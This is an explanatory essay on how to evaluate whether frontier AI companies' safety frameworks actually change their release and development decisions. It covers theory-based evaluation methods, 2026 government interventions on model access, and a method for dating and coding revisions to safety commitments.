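# Testing whether AI safety frameworks change company decisions: theory-based evaluation of frontier lab commitments

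## What safety frameworks promise, and why keeping a promise does not show that it mattered

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and handle severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

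Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and lawmakers in California and New York have since created legal duties around them. Supporters of the frameworks or the laws hope that a company's written commitments will at some point change what it does, for example by leading it to test for longer, add a safeguard or hold back a model. Whether that happens is a causal question, and outsiders cannot answer it by checking whether companies keep their promises, because a company can keep a promise to do what it would have done anyway or break one that still slowed it down.

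### What a framework contains

Safety frameworks are built from conditional promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and has encouraged companies to adopt it, described the general form of these promises in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the company must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could talk a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

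Published frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and state how the company will respond if a model reaches one. Most also include a test for whether a model has reached a threshold and assign someone to judge the result. In the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" when, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

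The test is harder to define. Nobody can run the direct version, which would mean recruiting amateurs to build and release a weapon with the model's help. Companies use easier substitutes, and when Karnofsky wrote, the most common were fairly simple, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails an easy test probably cannot do the hard task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Testers can also miss an ability because they prompted the model badly, and METR found a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in only seven of the twelve policies. The scores are therefore often open to dispute, and somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

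There are two broad kinds of safeguards. Weight security protects the model's numerical parameters from theft, because a thief could use them to run the model and undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Deployment safeguards use refusal training, monitoring or restricted access to limit what users can get from the deployed model. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve policies and weight security in eleven.

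Frameworks differ in who makes decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm. Amazon's framework leaves the development team to apply safeguards once a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic announced its first policy, it said only its board could change the policy, after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. An evaluator needs these details early, because a framework can change a decision only by changing what a particular person or committee does.

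The promises also differ in strength. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI writes that it does "not deploy" High models until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, whereas xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, the company would put a model on hold *or* add further protocols if its safeguards were late. A promise that leaves a company that much discretion would be hard to break, so an outsider learns little from seeing it kept.

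### From voluntary pledges to legal duties

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint pledges at the White House on July 21, 2023. The official fact sheet is in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy texts, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems internally and externally before release, protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. They set no thresholds, and the fact sheet does not specify what a company should do if a test goes badly.

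Two months later, Anthropic proposed an answer in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on September 19. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed the models it had at the time at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities still too weak or unreliable to matter much. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy. Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could not meet the safety standard for the level they had reached (a commitment it has since dropped). It credited the idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group now called METR, so METR's comparison of frameworks comes from an organization that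 helped invent them.

The idea spread at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had signed by February 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds. METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published framework includes ten of the original sixteen. It omits IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung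 Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

California then gave the documents legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients. The main duty falls on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the statute, which is available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must:

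- write, publish, implement and comply with a framework;
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements in good faith.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the duty. The statute requires developers to describe their approach to thresholds and safeguards but sets no minimum for either.

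New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version on March 27, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's framework duty but is somewhat stricter. Developers must describe their approach "in detail", report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days, and face penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a companion to the EU's AI Act, agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, according to the passage that METR reproduces.

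These laws give an evaluator better documents, but they also make it harder to tell whether a framework itself changed a decision. A company that followed its framework in 2026 might have done so for fear of a fine under SB 53, but that fear cannot explain a decision made in 2024.

### Compliance and contribution

A company complies with its safety framework when it does what it committed to, whatever the reason. The framework's contribution is the part it played, along with other causes, in the company's decision. An evaluator can judge compliance by comparing the company's conduct with the framework's text. Judging contribution requires comparing the decision with what the same company would have decided at the same moment if it had never adopted the framework, which nobody can observe.

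The two can come apart in both directions. All four cases below are invented.

| | The framework influenced the decision | The framework did not influence the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The company followed its commitment** | Tests show that a model has crossed a biological-weapons threshold. Managers had planned to release it that week. They hold it for two months to build the filters that the framework requires. | A company commits to publishing an acceptable use policy. It already has one, and it goes on publishing it. |
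| **The company did not follow its commitment** | A company commits to giving outside testers six weeks before any release. Managers who would otherwise have released the model at once give the testers four weeks, then release it. | A company commits to publishing a risk report with every model. It releases a model on the planned date without one, and nobody involved brings up the framework. |

It is easy to find promises in real safety frameworks that a company can keep without changing what it does. In 2023 Anthropic committed to a list of ASL-2 measures for its existing models, including model cards (public descriptions of a model's abilities and limits), an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report dangerous outputs. The company wrote that these measures overlapped substantially with its White House pledges, and that the new commitments would not alter its current products beyond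 safety practices it already had. An auditor who marked those promises as kept would have been right, but would have learned almost nothing about whether the policy had changed anything. A promise to continue a practice can still start to matter later, when money is short and someone proposes to drop it. Anthropic also committed at ASL-2 to regular tests for ASL-3 warning signs, which seems less like something it was already doing.

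A company that promises to hold back dangerous models keeps that promise without doing anything until a model is dangerous enough to trigger it.

Anthropic has offered a possible example of a commitment that it kept and that changed what it did. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes the company's statement that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. (Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.) If the statement is accurate, the framework was affecting budgets well before any model reached the threshold, and an evaluator who looked only at release dates would miss this effect. But Anthropic is describing the benefits of its own policy. A fast-growing firm with weights worth stealing would have hired security staff anyway, and the quotation doesn't show how many of the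 hires were due to the policy.

A compliance score handles the broken promise in the table worst. It correctly records a violation but leaves out the testers' four extra weeks. A framework can also influence a company by making it less cautious. When a model tests below a threshold, managers may take the result as permission to release it, when more worried colleagues would otherwise have persuaded them to hold it back.

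### Why there is no control group

Evaluators usually estimate what would have happened without a policy by comparing people or organizations it affected with others it did not. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, lists conditions that make this comparison less feasible. Safety frameworks meet five of them: small samples, an intervention that adapts over time, subjective allocation, a simultaneous launch, and no equivalent comparison group.

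The first problem is the small sample. Suppose six of the twelve companies had strict frameworks and six had loose ones, and that in some year five of the strict six delayed a release but only one of the loose six did. Even for a difference this striking, Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small tables of counts, gives a probability of about 8% that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in either direction. Researchers conventionally want less than 5%.

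Each company wrote its own safety framework. Leaders who worry about catastrophe will tend to write a strict one, and they will also tend to release models cautiously whether or not they have one. If we compared companies with strict and loose frameworks, we would therefore attribute the effect of the leaders' beliefs to the frameworks, and including more companies would not fix this.

Comparing a company with its own past avoids that problem, at least while the leadership stays the same, but too much else changes at once. The original Seoul signatories made their commitments on the same day with the same deadline, and SB 53 took effect on one date for every developer it covers. The frameworks also kept changing. By December 2025, Anthropic's policy had reached version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's had reached version 3.0. The biggest problem for a before-and-after study is that a threshold starts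 to bind when models become dangerous, and a company with no framework might also become careful at that point.

Frameworks can also affect companies that don't have them. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic hoped that if other labs adopted its policy as a standard, they would begin a "race to the top" in which they competed to solve safety problems. If rivals became more careful in response, a comparison between them and Anthropic would show little difference, and the better the policy had worked, the smaller the difference would be.

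Some statistical methods work with few cases. With a synthetic control, the evaluator combines several untreated cases into a comparison for the treated one, then checks whether the two diverge after the policy begins. The UK government allows this for small samples but wants evidence that the cases moved together beforehand. Before September 2023, companies had made few release decisions about models that anyone thought capable of catastrophe, so there is hardly any earlier record to match on. Qualitative comparative analysis, in which the evaluator looks for combinations of factors that go with an outcome, is more suitable. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) recommends it for roughly ten to fifty cases, and twelve companies fall just within that range. But it requires comparable facts about every case, and many of the relevant facts are in the companies' internal records.

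### Three methods that do without one

The UK government suggests theory-based evaluation for situations like this. The evaluator sets out step by step how the policy is supposed to lead to the outcome, does the same for other possible causes, and looks for evidence that would fit one account but not the others. Three theory-based methods suit safety frameworks, but no published evaluation appears to have applied all three to them.

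Context-mechanism-outcome analysis, also known as realist evaluation, was developed by Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley in the 1990s and can be used to find out where and for whom a framework works. The evaluator predicts in advance that a given mechanism will produce a given outcome in a given context. The mechanism includes how people reason and what they choose when they meet the policy. For example, an evaluator might predict that a framework delays releases at companies where the safety team reports to the board, because managers there expect the directors to ask about it.

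Contribution analysis tests whether the framework was one of several causes of an outcome. The evaluator tries to show, in turn, that the theory of how the framework should work is plausible, that the company carried out the steps in it, that the expected results followed, and that other influences either did not contribute significantly or have been accounted for. The UK government warns against using the method where implementation varies widely. Implementation clearly varies between AI companies, so the method is safer to use on one company's decision than on the industry as a whole.

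In process tracing, an evaluator examines a single decision to see which explanation best fits the evidence it left. If the framework caused a delay, the evaluator would expect to find, for example, a memo from before the decision that cites the threshold. An explanation is much weaker if evidence it predicts is missing, and much stronger if the evaluator finds evidence that would be very surprising under any other explanation. The evaluator has to take the alternatives seriously and allow that two of them may both be true.

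All three methods can support a causal claim, but according to UK government guidance "none give precise estimates of effect sizes". Contribution analysis, according to the same guidance, provides only a reasoned argument that gives some level of confidence, not definitive proof. With good evidence, an evaluator might be able to conclude that a framework contributed to a month's delay in a release and that a rival's product launch did not. The evaluator could not use these methods to estimate precisely how many days of the delay were due to the framework.

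## Choosing the decisions to study and setting out how a framework could change them

A safety framework contains many commitments, and a company makes many decisions while the framework is in force, so nobody can trace them all at once. An evaluator can trace one commitment paired with one dated decision, but must also specify what the company would otherwise have done. Saying that the framework delayed a release means little without the earlier date. An evaluator could ask, for example, whether a commitment to have cyber safeguards ready before launch led a company to release its model in June rather than April.

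The evaluator has to quote the commitment from the version in force when the decision was made, and date the decision carefully. Managers often settle a launch date weeks before they announce it, and a document written after they settled it cannot have influenced them. A commitment can also affect decisions before the company publishes it, because staff who have seen a draft may start to adjust. The timeline should therefore start when people inside the company first learned of the commitment.

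Six kinds of decision are worth collecting:

- the release date of a model, including a release that went ahead on time;
- limits on who may use a model, inside the company as well as outside;
- safeguards that the company switches on, tightens or relaxes;
- a training run that the company delays, shrinks or stops;
- staff or money moved, such as the security hiring that Anthropic credited to its policy;
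- a declaration that a model has, or has not, crossed a threshold.

Outsiders can usually see release dates and access limits, but they seldom see a postponed training run or a changed budget. A study that relies on public events will therefore miss many of the effects a framework might have.

One well-known event can also contain several decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave a small group of partners access in April and opened the models to everyone in June. Its policy might explain why it held the models back in February but not why it released them in June.

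### Why the famous cases mislead

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, published a list criticizing Anthropic's conduct. He was unhappy with the company's response to the backlash over its leaked draft of a federal AI bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on October 21 with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to the company (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*, The Next Web).

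*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a newsletter post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out both lists. Calvin's nine items included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the draft bill, and the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei's list included support for California's SB 53, strict biological filters, the Mythos delay, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a contribution of stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei called four of Calvin's items ordinary business, defended two as necessary flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three better.

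Suppose both lists are accurate. Amodei picked decisions because they were costly and good for safety, so all nine have the kind of outcome that a framework is supposed to produce. His list would be the same whether the framework, the leaders' beliefs or something else had produced those decisions. Calvin picked decisions with the opposite outcome. Neither had reason to include the routine decisions in between. If Anthropic made 60 decisions affecting safety that year (an invented number), the two lists would leave 42 unclassified, and the share of cautious decisions could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

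Most of Amodei's items would not help test a safety framework, because thresholds and safeguards do not require a company to support export controls or give away stock. An evaluator could perhaps match the biological filters, the Mythos delay and the company's published risk reports to specific commitments. The other items may instead be evidence about Anthropic's character.

Famous decisions have other drawbacks as cases. Companies choose which ones to publicize. The stakes were usually high, so several causes probably contributed. Routine decisions, such as releasing a model on schedule after it scores well below a threshold, rarely make the news, but evaluators need them to estimate how often a framework makes a difference.

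It helps to list the decisions before looking at how they turned out. An evaluator could list every major model release over two years by the twelve companies that METR found had published frameworks, note which commitments applied to each release, and pick some of the releases at random. If the evaluator can study only a few cases, it also makes sense to choose some for how hard a test they provide.

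In a most-likely case, conditions favor an effect. The promise is firm, the test is clear, the safeguard is cheap and the people in charge helped write the policy. If the framework changed nothing there, it probably changes little elsewhere. A least-likely case has the opposite conditions, such as a company under heavy commercial pressure whose policy lists procedures that it "may utilize", as xAI's does. An effect there would suggest that frameworks also work in easier conditions.

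A case can be most-likely for two explanations at once, which complicates this reasoning. Anthropic seems a favorable place for a framework to work, but leaders who fear a catastrophe might hold back a dangerous model with or without a policy. A cautious decision at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence for the framework. A careless decision there would be more informative, since it would count against both explanations. The best evidence for a framework would come from a company whose leaders wanted to release a model, stood to make money from it, and held it back anyway.

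### From a written threshold to a changed decision

After picking a decision, the evaluator writes down how the commitment could have changed it. The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation*, a guide based on the bank's evaluations of its own work, recommends starting with a timeline. The evaluator then identifies the barriers that would have blocked the change and how people could have overcome them. For each step, the evaluator writes who acts, what they do and why, giving the reason in a clause that begins with "because". The guide advises concentrating on a few key episodes, since nobody can find evidence for every meeting and email.

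The theory of change for a safety framework has six links.

| Link | What it assumes | What would be visible if it held | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company writes a threshold. | The text obliges a particular person or committee to respond in a particular way. | A dated version with firm wording and a named decision-maker | The wording is optional, or loose enough to fit any decision. |
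| Staff test the model. | The test can detect the dangerous ability, and it ends before managers decide. | A test report that predates the decision | The test is too easy or too weak, or the results arrive after managers have fixed the launch. |
| Someone declares the result. | The person who judges the scores will report bad news. | A signed determination that discusses borderline scores and disagreements | The person calls the result inconclusive, or orders more tests until the launch has passed. |
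| The policy requires a safeguard. | The company does not already have the safeguard. | A list of missing measures, and work that starts after the declaration | The safeguard already exists, or managers reinterpret the requirement. |
| Managers accept the cost. | The people who control the launch will give up time, money or a lead over rivals. | A forecast of lost sales, or a refused request for an exception | Managers grant the exception or rewrite the commitment. |
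| The decision changes. | Managers had a different plan and dropped it because of the requirement. | The earlier plan, and a message that changes it and gives the reason | There was no other plan, or something else had already changed it. |

With actors and reasons added, a successful case might go like this. The testing team tells the safety officer that the model has crossed the biology threshold, because the policy requires the team to report any score above a set level. The safety officer declares the threshold crossed, because the board will read the test report and would notice an omission. Engineers start building a filter, because the policy forbids a launch without one. The chief executive moves the launch from April to June, because the filter isn't ready and an exception would need the board's consent. Any of these reasons could be wrong. For example, the chief executive might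 have moved the launch because a shipment of chips was late, and the filter might then have been finished with time to spare.

A framework can fail to change a decision even when most of the six links in this theory hold. If each link held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 26%. The links are probably not independent, since a company that tests carefully is also more likely to report honestly, and that would raise the figure.

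At Anthropic, even the first link now takes some work to establish. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the third version of the policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under one recommendation, a developer whose model reaches certain thresholds should make a strong case that it is not adding much to the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promises to work toward these recommendations but has not committed to follow them unilaterally or in all circumstances. Earlier versions presented some of them as unilateral commitments. An evaluator who paired a decision made under the new version with a sentence from the recommendations would be testing a promise that Anthropic had not made. According to Calvin, Anthropic has a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework" with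 no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company, so the evaluator also has to record which document each commitment comes from.

Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold is a step where the theory is likely to fail. The person who declares it knows that doing so may delay a launch, and Holden Karnofsky has described pressure not to declare capabilities for this kind of reason. A strict response to a threshold could therefore make a company slower to admit that it has reached one.

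There is some public evidence about accepted costs. With Fable 5, one of the two models that the US government restricted in June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this change had "real costs for us with customers". This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because business customers tend to dislike having their data stored. It supports only the link about accepted costs, so the evaluator would still need to find a commitment that called for the change and some sign that Anthropic would not have made the change anyway.

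The last link is the hardest to check from outside because it requires evidence of a plan the company abandoned, and companies announce abandoned launch dates less readily than actual ones.

### Four routes of influence

The six links describe how a framework could affect the decisions that the company that wrote it makes about tested models. Frameworks can also affect earlier decisions, work through people outside the company, or influence other companies.

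One way a framework could change decisions is by setting deadlines for internal planning. Managers who expect a model to reach a threshold next year have a reason to hire staff and build safeguards now, before any test result exists. An evaluator would look for budgets and project schedules that cite the threshold and predate the test. If this works well, the safeguards are ready on time and the framework never delays a launch.

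Reputation is another way a framework could change a decision. Managers may keep a commitment because they expect customers, employees or journalists to punish a breach, but outsiders can punish only a breach they are able to notice. Amodei's reply to Calvin suggests that Anthropic's leaders care about such criticism, but it doesn't show that they would change a release in response. Reputation can also work against caution. According to Amodei, biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's filters are, and rivals sometimes use this to win customers, as Constantin reported.

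Rivals can copy a commitment within hours, at least in words. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Dario Is Right*, a newsletter post (Grech, 2026), reports that within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same". Amodei made the commitment in an essay, but one made in a safety framework could influence rivals in the same way. The evidence of influence is unusually direct because Altman named the person he was following. So far, it shows only that OpenAI copied the promise. To show that Anthropic's commitment also changed what OpenAI did, an evaluator would need to know when outside evaluators started work at OpenAI and whether the company had already planned to invite them.

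A framework can also change decisions by becoming law. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks, and that it argued for a stronger version. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the risk threshold in the leaked federal bill came directly from California law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces Cimino's statement and objects that the threshold is too high. If it is, legislation can also spread weak thresholds.

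Because of this last route, how to treat legal duty depends on the question being studied. SB 53 is one way that frameworks as a group might have changed the AI industry. But in a study of whether a company's own policy changed a particular launch, fear of the state's attorney general is a rival explanation. The evaluator therefore has to choose the question before sorting the evidence.

### The rival explanations

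Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were costly to Anthropic, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the decision, sometimes in ways the public could not see. An evaluator should test every case against the same list of rival explanations, because one who makes up a new list each time may think only of weak ones. The list should include at least commercial interest, compute shortage, legal duty, government pressure, competitors' moves and leaders' convictions. The four months for which Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models illustrate how to use it.

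A company can profit from limiting access to a model, by charging a few customers a high price or using scarcity as publicity. Amodei claims that the Mythos delay was instead bad for business, writing that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, this is strong evidence against commercial interest as the reason for the delay. But he is defending the decision, so an evaluator would want to compare his estimate with sales forecasts from February.

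A compute shortage could produce the same pattern of access. Serving a large model to everyone takes many chips, and a company without enough of them has to ration access whatever its policy requires. The $500 billion in compute deals on Calvin's list is consistent with a shortage of chips, but also with an expectation of growth. Capacity records would be better evidence, especially if access widened in the same week that new chips came online.

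SB 53 had taken effect on January 1, so legal duty was a possible cause of the delay throughout the four months. If Anthropic's framework required the delay, then the law did too.

A rival close behind gives a company a reason to end a delay early, while a rival's accident might give it a reason to wait. Competition can also lead a company to change the commitment itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". An evaluator who finds that a company kept its promise should therefore check whether the company had recently made the promise easier to keep.

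The leaders' convictions are the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Amodei has said that in the summer of 2022 he decided against releasing a powerful Anthropic model, though Futurism somewhat scornfully treats the story as part of the company's image-making. Anthropic did not have a scaling policy until September 2023. If the story is accurate, the same chief executive had already made the same kind of decision without a framework, and the Mythos delay might have happened without one too. The comparison is imperfect because the consequences of waiting may have been very different in 2022. But it is the closest public evidence of how Anthropic would act without its policy, and it does not support the claim that the policy caused the delay.

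Rival explanations can also both be right and reinforce each other. In one of its own evaluations, the World Bank examined how it had influenced a country's reforms. The team first treated the bank's dialogue with national officials and its work with a local think tank as competing explanations, but interviews showed that the two had reinforced each other. A framework and a worried chief executive might do the same. A chief executive who already wants to wait could point to the published policy when investors ask why the company isn't selling its best model.

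### Government pressure in June 2026

Government pressure can produce decisions that look as if a safety framework caused them. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that provided for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would share frontier models with the government. Just Security noted that the order created no licensing requirement.

Ten days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department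 lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it wrote that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It stood by its safeguards and disagreed with the order, but obeyed it.

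Public evidence does not show that Anthropic's framework played any part in the model's withdrawal. The company had judged the model safe enough to sell and said so while taking it down. In a spreadsheet of access limits, the case would still look like a framework working as intended, because the company withdrew the model after someone reported a weakness in a safeguard.

The government's motive is less clear. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that officials did not rely on formal tests or agreed thresholds, and that they may have acted out of concern for safety or dislike of Anthropic. Someone evaluating the government's policy would need to know which, but the answer matters much less for evaluating Anthropic's framework because both motives lie outside the company.

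OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Altman told staff on June 24 that the company would release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked it to. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, about two weeks after the limited release began.

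The Information compared this with Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April. In both cases, a company shared a powerful new model with selected partners but not with the public. Anthropic says it limited the release because stronger cyber safeguards were needed, while OpenAI says it was responding to a government request. A study that counted staged releases as signs of a working framework would count both, despite the different stated reasons.

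An evaluator should judge government pressure by whether it changed the company's plan, not by whether it was legally binding. After the limits on GPT 5.6 ended, a White House official said that companies needed no permission and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That may be legally correct, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary. But OpenAI had just watched the government force its main rival's best models off the market, so the government's request may have been hard to refuse. OpenAI agreed while objecting that such a process should not "become the long-term default", as DW reported, which suggests that it would have preferred a wider launch.

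OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could still have affected another part of the same launch. OpenAI wrote that it had spent several weeks beforehand attacking and strengthening the model's safeguards. The framework might explain that work even if the government's request explains the limited access, so the evaluator should record the safeguards and the access limits as separate decisions and test each one.

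Government pressure will be harder to rule out as the reason for a company's decision from now on. A company may hold a model back merely because it expects a government request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models in October 2026, and describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders therefore cannot check a company's decision against what the government wanted. Launches from 2024 and 2025 include fewer dangerous models to study, but they came before both SB 53 and the June interventions, so an evaluator does not have to rule out either as an explanation.

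## Building a dated record of commitments kept, revised and dropped

Companies revise their frameworks often, so finding the wording in force on the date of a decision can take work. Anthropic published nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and xAI published five versions of its framework between February 2025 and June 2026.

An evaluator who works from the wrong version of a framework can miss a problem entirely. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that xAI released Grok 4 in July, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyber ability, and published a final framework without them in August. xAI could reply that the draft was not binding, but an evaluator who had only the August text would not know that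 the thresholds had existed.

*Silent Revision* (2026), by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most thorough public record of changes to companies' safety commitments. It collects the frameworks of twelve companies and traces what happened to individual commitments from one version to the next. The data are public, and an evaluator can reuse much of the method.

### Collecting and dating the versions

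The evaluator can start with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which indexes published frameworks and names companies that had promised one but not produced it. The evaluator then looks for older versions. Zhu searched the companies' own framework pages and version histories, then their announcements, then the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. Zhu used other people's trackers only to find candidates, and never took a gap in the numbering as evidence that a version existed.

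For each version, the evaluator saves the original file, a plain-text copy, the source, and the publication and retrieval dates. Zhu also recorded a hash of each file, a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters even one character.

That precaution was useful because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only fixed typos or links, but Meta's changed what the company had promised. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework on February 3, 2025, and by March 28 a different text was online under the same number, so a citation of "version 1.1" could refer to either text. The original applied to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available, while the replacement applied only to models that exceeded them.

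Companion documents are also worth saving, because a commitment that disappears from a framework may reappear in one of them. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy California's SB 53, went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu looked for the first three, Anthropic had taken them off the site that hosts the document. Outsiders can read Anthropic's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts unless someone kept copies.

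Finally, the evaluator saves whatever the company published about each revision, such as a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a copy with every edit marked).

### Splitting the text and matching each commitment to its successor

The next step is to split each version into individual commitments. Zhu counted any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, including conditional promises and descriptions of current practice such as "we test every model". Zhu excluded definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests.

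The evaluator then looks in the next version for the passage on the same subject, even if the company has moved or reworded it, and assigns one of six codes. The examples below of strengthened and added commitments are invented, and the others come from Zhu's study.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | Nothing material changed. | A company renumbers its capability levels but keeps their force and scope. |
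| Strengthened | The commitment binds the company more tightly. | A company that tested its models every year commits to testing them every six months. |
| Weakened | The commitment binds the company less tightly. | Microsoft had committed to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. |
| Removed | The commitment has no successor. | In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. |
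| Relocated | The commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. | Anthropic's commitments on security audits moved to its compliance framework. |
| Added | The commitment has no predecessor. | A company commits for the first time to a yearly outside audit. |

In Zhu's scheme, a change is material if it affects a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For firmness, "will" ranks above "aim to", which ranks above "may". If a company promises tests for four named risks and later names only three, the change is material if the original list was introduced with "including", but not if it was introduced with "for example".

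Some commitments become stricter in one respect and looser in another. Zhu coded these as weakened and flagged them as mixed. This rule slightly raises the overall share of weakenings, which is 75% with the 54 mixed cases and 70% without them.

The evaluator also records whether the company told readers about each material change. A change is announced if someone reading only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. For example, Microsoft's changelog for 2026 mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", from which a reader could not tell that the company had halved the frequency of updates. A change is silent if the account doesn't point to it.

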